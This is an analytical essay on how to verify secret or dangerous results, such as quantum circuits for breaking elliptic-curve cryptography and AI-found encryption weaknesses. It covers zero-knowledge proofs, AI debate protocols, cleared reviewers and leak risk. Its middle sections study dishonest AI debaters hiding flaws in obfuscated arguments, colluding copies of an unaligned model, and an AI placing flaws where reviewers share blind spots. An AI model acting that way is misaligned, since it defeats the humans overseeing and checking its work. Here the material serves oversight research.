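Google patched the program and published new proofs for the same circuits, and its claims stood. Before the patch, a valid proof could have come from a real discovery or a forgery, and readers had to rely on Google's reputation to tell which. Ryan could find the bugs because Google had released the testing program with clear instructions. A custodian should release its own testing program the same way, well before anyone relies on a proof, and pay outsiders to try to forge one.

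### Schrottenloher's independent circuits

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published his own circuits for the same task. That was 63 days after Google's publication, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), an article by the consultant Marin Ivezic. The circuits in Schrottenloher's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. ECDSA.Fail soon improved on both.

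| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, leading July entry adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits gave the right answer on 10,000 random inputs. He published the design and the code, so anyone can repeat the test or look for mistakes, which Google's proof did not allow.

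He took his main idea from a paper that Google researchers had published the previous October. The hardest part of adding two points is a division, which computers do with a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors. Because a quantum circuit must be reversible, it can't discard its intermediate results, and earlier designs carried several long numbers through the whole calculation. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, found a more compact way while working on a different quantum algorithm. Their circuit records the choice made at each step of Euclid's method, then replays the record to get the answer. As the numbers shrink, the circuit stores the record in the qubits this frees.

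The connection to codebreaking was easy to find. Gidney co-wrote both papers, and he admits the team knew that anyone could discover the secret by reading its earlier work. An abstract for a physics meeting in March 2026, also titled *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, described the improvements as "broadly applicable, including to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm". The discrete logarithm is the problem of finding k.

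Google's announcement narrowed the search further. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of the proof revealed two features of their approach, but argued that neither would surprise an expert because earlier designs shared them. They also disclosed that the number of qubits was about 4.5 times the length of the key in bits. In April, Ryan showed what a reader could infer from such figures. One well-known method of division needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps, so a circuit as small as Google's had to avoid adding those qubits somehow. This reasoning would tell an expert which part of the circuit to redesign. Schrottenloher took the overall structure of the attack from Google's paper, so he could concentrate on the division.

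Other researchers later explored designs that Google had not announced. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the attack to 835 qubits in July, but this version needs about 2 billion Toffoli gates, roughly 24 times as many as Google's smaller circuit.

### Gidney's objections

On the day Schrottenloher's work appeared, Gidney congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons to expect such secrecy to fail again, even if a team had not already published its main idea.

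- **Secrecy attracts attention.** Few people work on quantum computing, and Gidney thinks that publicity could multiply the number working on a particular problem by a hundred. ECDSA.Fail came about as a direct result of Google's paper.
- **Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.** Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
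- **The proof identifies people worth threatening.** It doesn't reveal the secret, but it tells criminals and hostile governments who knows it. Gidney considers this a serious danger once quantum computers can run such attacks.

The first two objections apply to any credible announcement, with or without a zero-knowledge proof. Google could have avoided them by saying nothing, but then defenders would have kept planning around figures that were far too optimistic. Publishing the circuits would have avoided the third objection, because there is little point in threatening someone for a public method, but it would also have given attackers the circuits on the first day.

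Trail of Bits and Symbolic Software point out that outsiders can confirm that a secret circuit meets the stated limits, but can't improve it or find mistakes in the reasoning around it. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show people that they need to fix a weakness, but can't replace eventually publishing the details, because defenders use them too. Symbolic Software worries that less trustworthy groups will cite Google's example when they ask people to accept claims that nobody can fully examine.

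### The case for the method

Defenders could use Google's estimates from the first day. Within days, Symbolic Software told all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. It called Google's result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence, and acted because switching too early wastes some money and computing power, while switching too late may expose secrets permanently. It also asked other teams to reproduce the estimates, and Schrottenloher did so two months later. His work ended the secrecy, but it also gave defenders better evidence than the proof had.

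The circuits stayed secret for 63 days after the announcement. This added little safety, because no attacker had a machine that could run them. Google planned to finish moving its own systems to the new cryptography in 2029, at least 1,000 days after the announcement, so the secret lasted for about 6% of the time that even a well-prepared company needed. Gidney called the benefits negligible. The same 63 days would have been enough for a software flaw that criminals could exploit at once and most users could patch within a month.

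A custodian should therefore compare how long defenders need with how long the secret is likely to last. One way to estimate how long it will last is to ask capable people who have not seen the derivation to rebuild it from the draft announcement and everything the team has published. AI agents can try too, but their failure would be only weak evidence that the secret is safe. Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent in ECDSA.Fail had connected Google's earlier paper to the problem before Schrottenloher did. But the competition was then only days old and had few entrants, and the agents quickly used the idea once his paper was out.

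## Debate and interactive proofs when the answer depends on outside facts

Google could prove its claim because a program can test a circuit. Many other claims depend on outside facts, such as the result of a laboratory test of an antitoxin or a lawyer's view of whether a contract protects the bank. A formal statement can include the laboratory or the lawyer only as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. No one can prove the answer from axioms, so the checker has to consult the oracle or trust someone who has.

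Consulting an outside source about everything can be too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI that drafts a long contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but having experts read them all would cost too much. Computer scientists have found several ways for a checker with little time to question a far more capable AI. Most of these save effort but do little to keep a derivation secret.

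### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose an AI adds up a formula's values over every combination of 0s and 1s as inputs and reports the total. With 30 inputs, that is about a billion values. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets the bank check the total by evaluating the formula only once.

The formula g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Its four possible values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct total is 10. All arithmetic is done modulo 101, which means each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 101.

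1. The AI claims that the total is 10. It also sends the line 4x + 3, which it says equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The bank checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The line gives 23 there, so the AI must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
3. The AI sends the line 13y + 5, which it says equals g(5, y).
4. The bank checks that this line's values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23. It picks another random number, say 7, where the line gives 96.
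5. The bank works out g(5, 7) for itself. The answer is 70 + 5 + 21 = 96, so it accepts the total.

If the AI claims a total of 12, it needs a first line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 6x + 3. The correct line is 4x + 3, and two different lines agree at no more than one point. At x = 5 the false line gives 33 instead of 23, so the AI has a second false total to defend. It can avoid detection only if one of the bank's random numbers is a point where a false line meets the true one, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 101. Using a much larger prime than 101 makes this chance, called the soundness error, negligible.

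Adi Shamir used this method to prove that a fast verifier can check any calculation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take too long to wait for. But the method fails when g depends on laboratory results. The original sum used only the inputs 0 and 1, while the last step needs the value at (5, 7). If 0 and 1 mean leaving out or including a chemical group, a laboratory can test both molecules, but no molecule corresponds to 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false for calculations that may consult an arbitrary black box.

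### Debate over a single step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which one AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge decides who is right. The judge can be much weaker than either AI because the debate narrows the disagreement to something small.

Suppose the defender's derivation has about a million steps. The defender states what it had established by the halfway point, and the attacker says which half contains a mistake. They keep splitting the disputed half this way. After 20 splits, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If that step depends on an oracle, the judge asks the oracle about it. The method needs no algebra, so it works for questions that a laboratory or a lawyer must answer as well as for formulas.

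The 2018 theory assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. In the *doubly-efficient debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest AI needs little more computing power than carrying out the reasoning would take, even if its opponent's power is unlimited. The number of questions human judges must answer doesn't grow with the length of the derivation. In one example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the other AI objects, human raters examine only that study, and the first AI wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

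The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One of the two AIs argues honestly.
- The defender can write out a full argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.
- Both AIs can predict how people would answer each question.
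- Small shifts in people's answers cannot change the conclusion much.

Checking a claim can also take many debates and human answers. When human answers vary, the proof guarantees only that a debate accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%. A checker who starts at even odds would be only 60% confident after one debate, and would need the majority verdict of roughly 130 independent debates to be right 99% of the time. The published protocol's constants are also so cautious that, for a conclusion that depends directly on one human judgement, settling a single objection takes about 20 million answers. A practical version would have to use far fewer, and the theorem would not cover it.

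### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest attacker may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they discovered this in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

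They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test proves that it can be factored but doesn't find the factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debate continues into either half, the honest debater faces the same choice again, and the single claim that finally reaches the judge is almost certainly true.

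Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. The debaters built them by repeatedly choosing plausible subclaims that each had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. After enough subclaims, a debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

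An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and its opponent can still claim that it has a mistake somewhere. The judge then has no good way to tell it from a flawed argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. Debate therefore has the same weakness as spot checks whenever the opponent doesn't know where to look for a flaw.

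### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second AI's task. The *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller subclaims until a human settles the last one. The prover earns points only by showing that the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named.

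Suppose a claim depends on four subclaims all being true, and both AIs know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points the rest of the time, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw for this to work.

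An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim it raises and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. If a conclusion instead needs all of 10,000 steps to be right, a 0.01% doubt about each step could make it certain that at least one is wrong.

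An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, because the estimator can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. This protects the bank from false claims that rely on instability, as long as the estimator has enough computing power. But it may also make the bank reject a true warning about its cipher, since most mathematical proofs fail if one step fails.

That power can be considerable. The estimator's work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over 10 billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of splitting. At the drug example's level of stability, the guaranteed average reward after five levels is 1/4,096 of a point. Detecting a margin that small multiplies the estimator's work by about 17 million.

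Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose in their July 2026 version that an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Other problems remain open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that the new method drops counterarguments, and that the honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the institute says that debate also needs good human input and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies.

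### Checking without an opponent

All these forms of debate need at least one of the AIs to be honest. If both are copies of one unaligned model, they might cooperate to pass a false claim. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to assuming that one AI is honest and that both are equally able. They return to a single prover, despite an earlier theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no efficient check of this kind works for every claim that depends on an oracle. For example, if a conclusion depends on every one of a million laboratory results, a verifier that checks only some of them can miss one that would change the conclusion.

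Chen and colleagues avoid this limit when the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover must show that its reasoning follows from a list of answers, and the verifier checks a random sample of that list against the oracle. If the conclusion holds with up to 1% of the answers wrong, a few hundred questions may be enough, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. A checker can sometimes make a conclusion more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

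Their other method needs just one question and works when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, like g in the sum-check example. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but someone with access to the whole database must calculate the answer. A laboratory can't be extended this way.

These methods require the claim to meet a condition instead of relying on trust in an opponent. But they don't hide the questions. To ask a laboratory whether a particular molecule binds to a toxin, a health ministry has to know the molecule.

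### Why testing gives away the molecule

Chiesa and colleagues proved in October 2026 that there is no general method of zero-knowledge proof, in which the verifier doesn't learn the secret, for claims that depend on an oracle. This holds even if the verifier may take far longer than the original calculation.

Suppose an AI designs an antitoxin whose structure would show a rival how to alter the toxin. The custodian wants to convince a health ministry that some molecule passes every required test, without revealing which one. Imagine a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. A tiny version has four molecules and two tests:

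| Molecule | Real results | Results the cheat pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | pass, fail | pass, fail |
| 01 | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| 10 | fail, pass | pass, pass |
| 11 | fail, fail | fail, fail |

In reality, no molecule passes both tests. A dishonest custodian picks molecule 10 at random and changes its results to two passes. It then runs the honest custodian's part of the protocol on the altered table and sends the ministry the resulting messages.

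Now suppose the altered table were the true one. An honest custodian with molecule 10 would send exactly the same messages, so the ministry could tell this case from the real one only by asking the laboratory about molecule 10. Because the ministry should accept the claim in this case and reject it in the real one, a reliable check must lead it to ask. Asking for a test result requires submitting the molecule's structure, so the ministry learns the secret when the claim is true.

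In a full-sized table, the ministry could not have found the molecule on its own. If each structure takes 100 bits to describe and there are 100 tests, a random molecule passes them all with probability 2^-100. The proof also rules out a much weaker kind of secrecy, in which the ministry may learn a lot about the molecule but not enough to work out one that passes. For large tables, the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing a working molecule must add up to more than 0.36. If the first two are 1% each, the ministry learns enough to name a working molecule in at least 34% of all random tables, including the many that contain no such molecule.

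The theorem treats test results as independent coin tosses, but the results of real chemical tests follow patterns. If a public program could predict the antitoxin's binding accurately enough, the custodian could run it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine and wouldn't need a laboratory. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, so a custodian who claims to have a method for a particular drug must explain what makes that drug's tests different.

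Adding a second AI doesn't help. If both debaters know the molecule, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, the judge and the attacker together act as a single verifier, and the same proof applies. The second case assumes that an honest attacker needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, as in doubly-efficient debate. In the version of doubly-efficient debate for claims with a witness, the defender announces the witness at the start, and secrecy was never an aim.

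### Letting the laboratory sign its answers

The ministry has to submit the molecule because it has no other way to know that a test result is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove that need by having the laboratory attach a digital signature to each result. They prove that every claim that depends on an oracle then has a zero-knowledge proof. The proof needs only a standard assumption, that nobody can find two files with the same hash. For the antitoxin, it could work like this:

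1. The laboratory publishes a key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. The custodian publishes a salted hash of the antitoxin's structure.
3. The custodian gives the laboratory a sample. The laboratory runs the tests and signs a record of the structure, each test and each result.
4. The custodian proves in zero knowledge that it has a structure matching the hash, along with validly signed results for that structure that meet every requirement.
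5. The ministry checks the proof. It never sees the structure or the signed records.

Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so the proof no longer requires consulting the laboratory. The published hash ties the proof to one antitoxin, so the custodian can't deliver a different one.

The simplest version of the protocol lets a false claim pass a single round up to about three quarters of the time, so reducing the chance to one in a trillion would take 97 rounds. Chiesa and colleagues expect newer proof systems to be much more efficient.

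The ministry no longer needs an honest opponent or a robust conclusion, but both it and the custodian now have to trust the laboratory in several ways:

- It must report results truthfully. A valid signature on a false result passes every later check.
- It must protect its signing key, because a thief with the key could invent any result.
- It must keep the structure secret, since it sees every molecule it tests.
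- It must confirm that the sample really has the structure in the signed record. If it copies the structure from the custodian's label, the custodian can submit one molecule and describe another.
- It must disclose repeated tests, by signing a single report that covers every attempt, so that the custodian can't show only the lucky ones.

The ministry must also trust the software that checks the proof, and Ryan's forgery of Google's proof shows how such software can fail. Using two laboratories would make it harder to fake a result, but would reveal the structure to one more organisation.

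Experts can sign their judgements too. In another of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, a doctor reviews an employee's medical records and signs answers to the questions that determine whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer can then check that the signed answers support the conclusion without reading the records. The signatures prove what the doctor said, but the employer still has to trust that the doctor is right.

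### Training AIs to prove and to check

These theorems describe ideal provers and verifiers. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained neural networks to play both parts and measured their performance. The first task, which used 10,000 graphs of about ten connected points each, was to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the numbering of their points. They limited the verifier so that it couldn't always solve the problem alone. When it could question a single prover over several rounds, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. Debate and a version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement on this task.

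In the second task, which was closer to real work, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. For each problem, the researchers took two correct human solutions and had a language model put a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds. Questioning one prover, or two cooperating provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

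The researchers also looked for the verifier's blind spots by running each test problem ten times and measuring the share of problems that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the protocols reduced this share considerably, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. Debate also did particularly well on this measure after a change to the training method.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested secrecy on the graph task. They trained an extra verifier to draw information out of the prover and a simulator to imitate their conversation, then penalised the prover when the imitation differed from the real conversation. Larger penalties generally reduced the difference, which suggests that training can make a prover reveal less. But zero knowledge must hold against every possible verifier, and they measured only the average difference with the one they had trained. A custodian should therefore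 not rely on this training to protect a dangerous derivation. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that their methods are far from ready to enforce safety in complex applications, and that training a prover partly means teaching it to mislead.

They also summarise three other studies from 2024. In one, debate worked better than questioning a single AI but only slightly better than letting the judge work alone. In another, training the debaters made the judge more accurate, while training a lone adviser did not. The models in these experiments are now far behind the best ones. Stronger models might be better at both finding flaws and hiding them.

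### When the disputed step is the dangerous one

Debate shows the judge very little of a derivation, but the attacker chooses which part. In the earlier derivation, 200 of the 10,000 steps contain the core of an attack. Opening ten steps at random would expose 0.2 core steps on average. But an attacker that wants to expose the secret can steer every debate to a core step, so ten debates could reveal ten of them. Each debate also reveals about 14 intermediate results on the way to the disputed step, and these may give away more than the step itself.

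In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can pressure the prover to defend a dangerous subclaim, even though the prover chooses which subclaim to debate next. If the estimator gives accurate probabilities for all the harmless subclaims and an absurdly low one for the dangerous subclaim, the prover can earn points only by defending the dangerous one.

As in a spot check, a refusal to show a step has to count as a failure. A hostile attacker can then defeat a true claim by disputing a step that the custodian cannot safely reveal. The only way to prevent this is to choose, before the debate begins, a judge who may see any step.

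If a program can judge the disputed step, the whole debate can take place inside a sealed computer that outputs only the verdict. But if the step needs a laboratory or an expert, someone outside has to see the question. A zero-knowledge proof could cover the whole derivation without a debate if the custodian got signed answers to every such question in advance. Debate is more useful when signed answers to 10,000 questions would cost too much and one trusted expert can settle the question in dispute. The custodian should still limit the number of debates and record every step they expose, because an attacker that loses one debate can dispute a different step in the next.

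## Re-derivation by cleared reviewers

Spot checks and debates can both reach a step that is too dangerous to show the bank, so cleared reviewers have to judge it. The bank gets only their verdict, so it needs to know how they worked, how many there were and whether they would all make the same mistakes.

### Reading the derivation or starting afresh

Reviewers can read the AI's derivation and look for errors, or they can see only the claim and try to derive it themselves (*fresh derivation*).

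Following an argument takes less time and skill than inventing one, but a reader sees the problem the way the author presents it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then had people judge the answers under a time limit. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. After the training, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, so an AI that was trying to might mislead people more often.

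Long derivations also wear readers down. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales was honest and the proof turned out to be right. An AI can write derivations of any length, including ones too long for reviewers to check fully.

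A team that starts afresh never reads the persuasive text, but it may fail even when the result is true. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate in secret without first sharing a key. Nobody at the agency found a practical method until Clifford Cocks did in 1973. If GCHQ had treated three years of failure as a refutation, it would have dropped a correct idea. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method without knowing about Cocks's. Independent rediscovery of this kind is about as strong a confirmation as a secret result can get.

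For illustration, suppose a reader passes 95% of right results, 30% of wrong ones that contain an honest mistake, and 70% of wrong ones built to deceive. Suppose also that a fresh team reproduces a right result 40% of the time and a wrong one, by making the same mistake, 1% of the time.

| Outcome | Belief in the result, from 50% |
|---|---|
| A reader passes it, and any flaw would be an honest mistake | 76% |
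| A reader passes it, and any flaw would be deliberate | 58% |
| A fresh team reaches the same result | 98% |
| A fresh team fails to reach it | 38% |

If cleared reviewers can re-derive a result, that is strong evidence that it is correct, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Success is even stronger evidence for an existence claim, such as "there is a practical attack on cipher A", because the reviewers can run their own attack and see whether it works.

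The drawback of re-derivation is that a team that succeeds has created a second attack, which may be faster than the AI's, and its notes need the same protection as the AI's derivation. Failed attempts that come close may be dangerous too.

The reviewers can combine the two methods by trying to derive the result themselves for a fixed time, writing down how far they got, and then reading the derivation. Having struggled with the problem, they will know where the hard part is and notice if the derivation skips over it. If they read the derivation first, their own attempt would no longer be independent.

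### Three reviewers and a shared blind spot

If one reviewer catches a flaw 70% of the time, three who work independently all miss it with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. The calculation depends entirely on the word "independently". Suppose that 20% of flaws are of a type that none of the reviewers would recognise, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same textbooks. Each catches 87.5% of the other flaws, so each still has an average of 70%. The chance that three of them miss a flaw is now

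0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not show the difference, because the first row is the same in both columns. These figures also cover only honest mistakes. An AI that knows about the blind spot will put its flaw there every time, and all ten reviewers will miss it.

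People often make the same mistakes even when they never confer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions were very reliable individually, but in a million tests two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different students made mistakes there.

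The bank should therefore seek reviewers with different backgrounds before it seeks more reviewers. In the example, a fourth reviewer with the same background lowers the chance of a miss from 20.2% to 20.0%. A fourth from another field who catches only half of all flaws, but whose misses are independent of the others', lowers it to about 10%. The custodian can look for blind spots by planting flaws in harmless derivations and recording which ones every reviewer misses. Reviewers should also write down their verdicts before they talk to each other.

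### Every reviewer is also a risk

Each person who learns the secret might reveal it, whether through carelessness, bribery, blackmail or a change of heart. If each of n insiders has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99^n

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
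| 3 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true rate, and it will vary with the secret's value and how carefully the custodian chooses people. But the table shows why a custodian should count everyone with access, including the reviewers' managers, the technicians who maintain their computers and whoever holds the escrow keys. Showing each reviewer only some steps limits what one leak can reveal, but it also gives each reviewer less to judge.

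When a secret must be kept for a long time, each extra reviewer adds substantially to the risk of a leak. Going from three reviewers to four raises the risk over ten years from 26% to 33%. If the reviewers are independent, the fourth also cuts the chance of missing a flaw from 2.7% to 0.8%. Whether to add the fourth depends on whether a false result or a leaked attack would do more harm.

The existence of a secret gets out more easily than its contents. In late November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing multiple reliable sources, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" about code-breaking (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). Neither company had announced any such thing. By 5 December, the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days (Cook, *Cryptography rumors are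 getting more specific*, 2026).

### The weaknesses found in 2026

The rumours had a basis in private talks that began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

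Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a more specific account from the New York Times. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October about a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and cryptocurrency wallets. They said OpenAI replicated the finding in November. The flaw reportedly affects only a "weaker version" of the method.

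The NSA asked the companies to stop this work. Anthropic's has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). In a notice it alone signed, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their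 Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret.

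Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the government had been referring to their findings. In their joint statement, the companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

### What an outsider can infer

The bank's head of security can be fairly confident that the companies found something real. The best evidence is that both brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so takes money and engineers' time, which makes it stronger evidence than a press statement, although a company might also hurry because it expects AI to find further weaknesses later.

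The NCSC's word is some further evidence that the discovery is valid, but it is hard to know how much, because Martin's account leaves out how anyone established this. British experts may have derived the result afresh, read the companies' work or run a demonstration. They may instead have accepted the NSA's assessment, in which case the two agencies count as one reviewer. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA, so the two may also share blind spots and interests.

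The official statements did not name the attack's target, but an expert narrowed it down within hours. The NSA told operators to remove several methods and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the two groups and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The New York Times pointed to elliptic curves five days later. Anyone looking for the attack could have made the same comparison.

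The inference was good but far from certain. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance never described the listed methods as broken, and that none of them was approved for the most sensitive systems anyway, so the list could have just repeated old rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, read the same document as a warning about RSA. Shostack (2026) records in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

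It is unclear how serious the weakness is. An attack that only a government could afford would be both "a significant threat" and "no immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse's remarks fit that reading, since he expected the threat to stay in "the domain of national security" and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

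An outsider can't even be sure that the discovery was new to everyone. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known of a weakness in 256-bit curves for a decade. Wang suspects this partly because the methods the agency still accepts as a stopgap come from a list it drew up in 2015. This is speculation, and it contradicts Whitehouse. But the NSA would have reason to call the discovery new even if it had been quietly using the weakness, so its statement can't settle whether the discovery was new.

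### Whether two discoveries count as two

Two laboratories separately reaching the same result may count as a fresh derivation, the strongest evidence in the table above, depending on what "separately" means.

The statement doesn't specify whether both companies found the same weakness. If Anthropic found one flaw and OpenAI another, the bank has two claims with one source each, and neither confirms the other.

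If it was the same weakness, OpenAI may or may not have known that Anthropic had found it. A hint would only slightly weaken the evidence that the attack is real, because OpenAI would still have needed to find one that worked. It matters far more for estimating how long the secret will last. If both teams found the attack without any hint, that would suggest a third could do so at any time. If OpenAI needed to hear that a weakness existed, a rival without that hint might take much longer, but the public statements have now given it to everyone.

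AI models may also share mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same text. With the earlier figures, if a second laboratory repeats a wrong result 1% of the time, its agreement raises confidence in the result from 50% to 98%. If common training raises that rate to 10%, confidence rises only to 80%. Shared mistakes are a bigger worry for an argument that people have to judge than for an attack that a computer can run.

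Each company could have disclosed slightly more by publishing a hash commitment when it made its discovery, so that outsiders could later establish what it knew and when. A cleared reviewer could compare the two derivations and publish only whether they are the same, which would reveal almost nothing to a rival.

Some estimates put China's AI models 90 days behind, according to a source in Geo News, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects foreign laboratories to need about a year to make such discoveries (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*). The 90-day figure is not absurd, since outsiders took 63 days to match Google's hidden quantum circuits.

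### The lattice papers of 30 November

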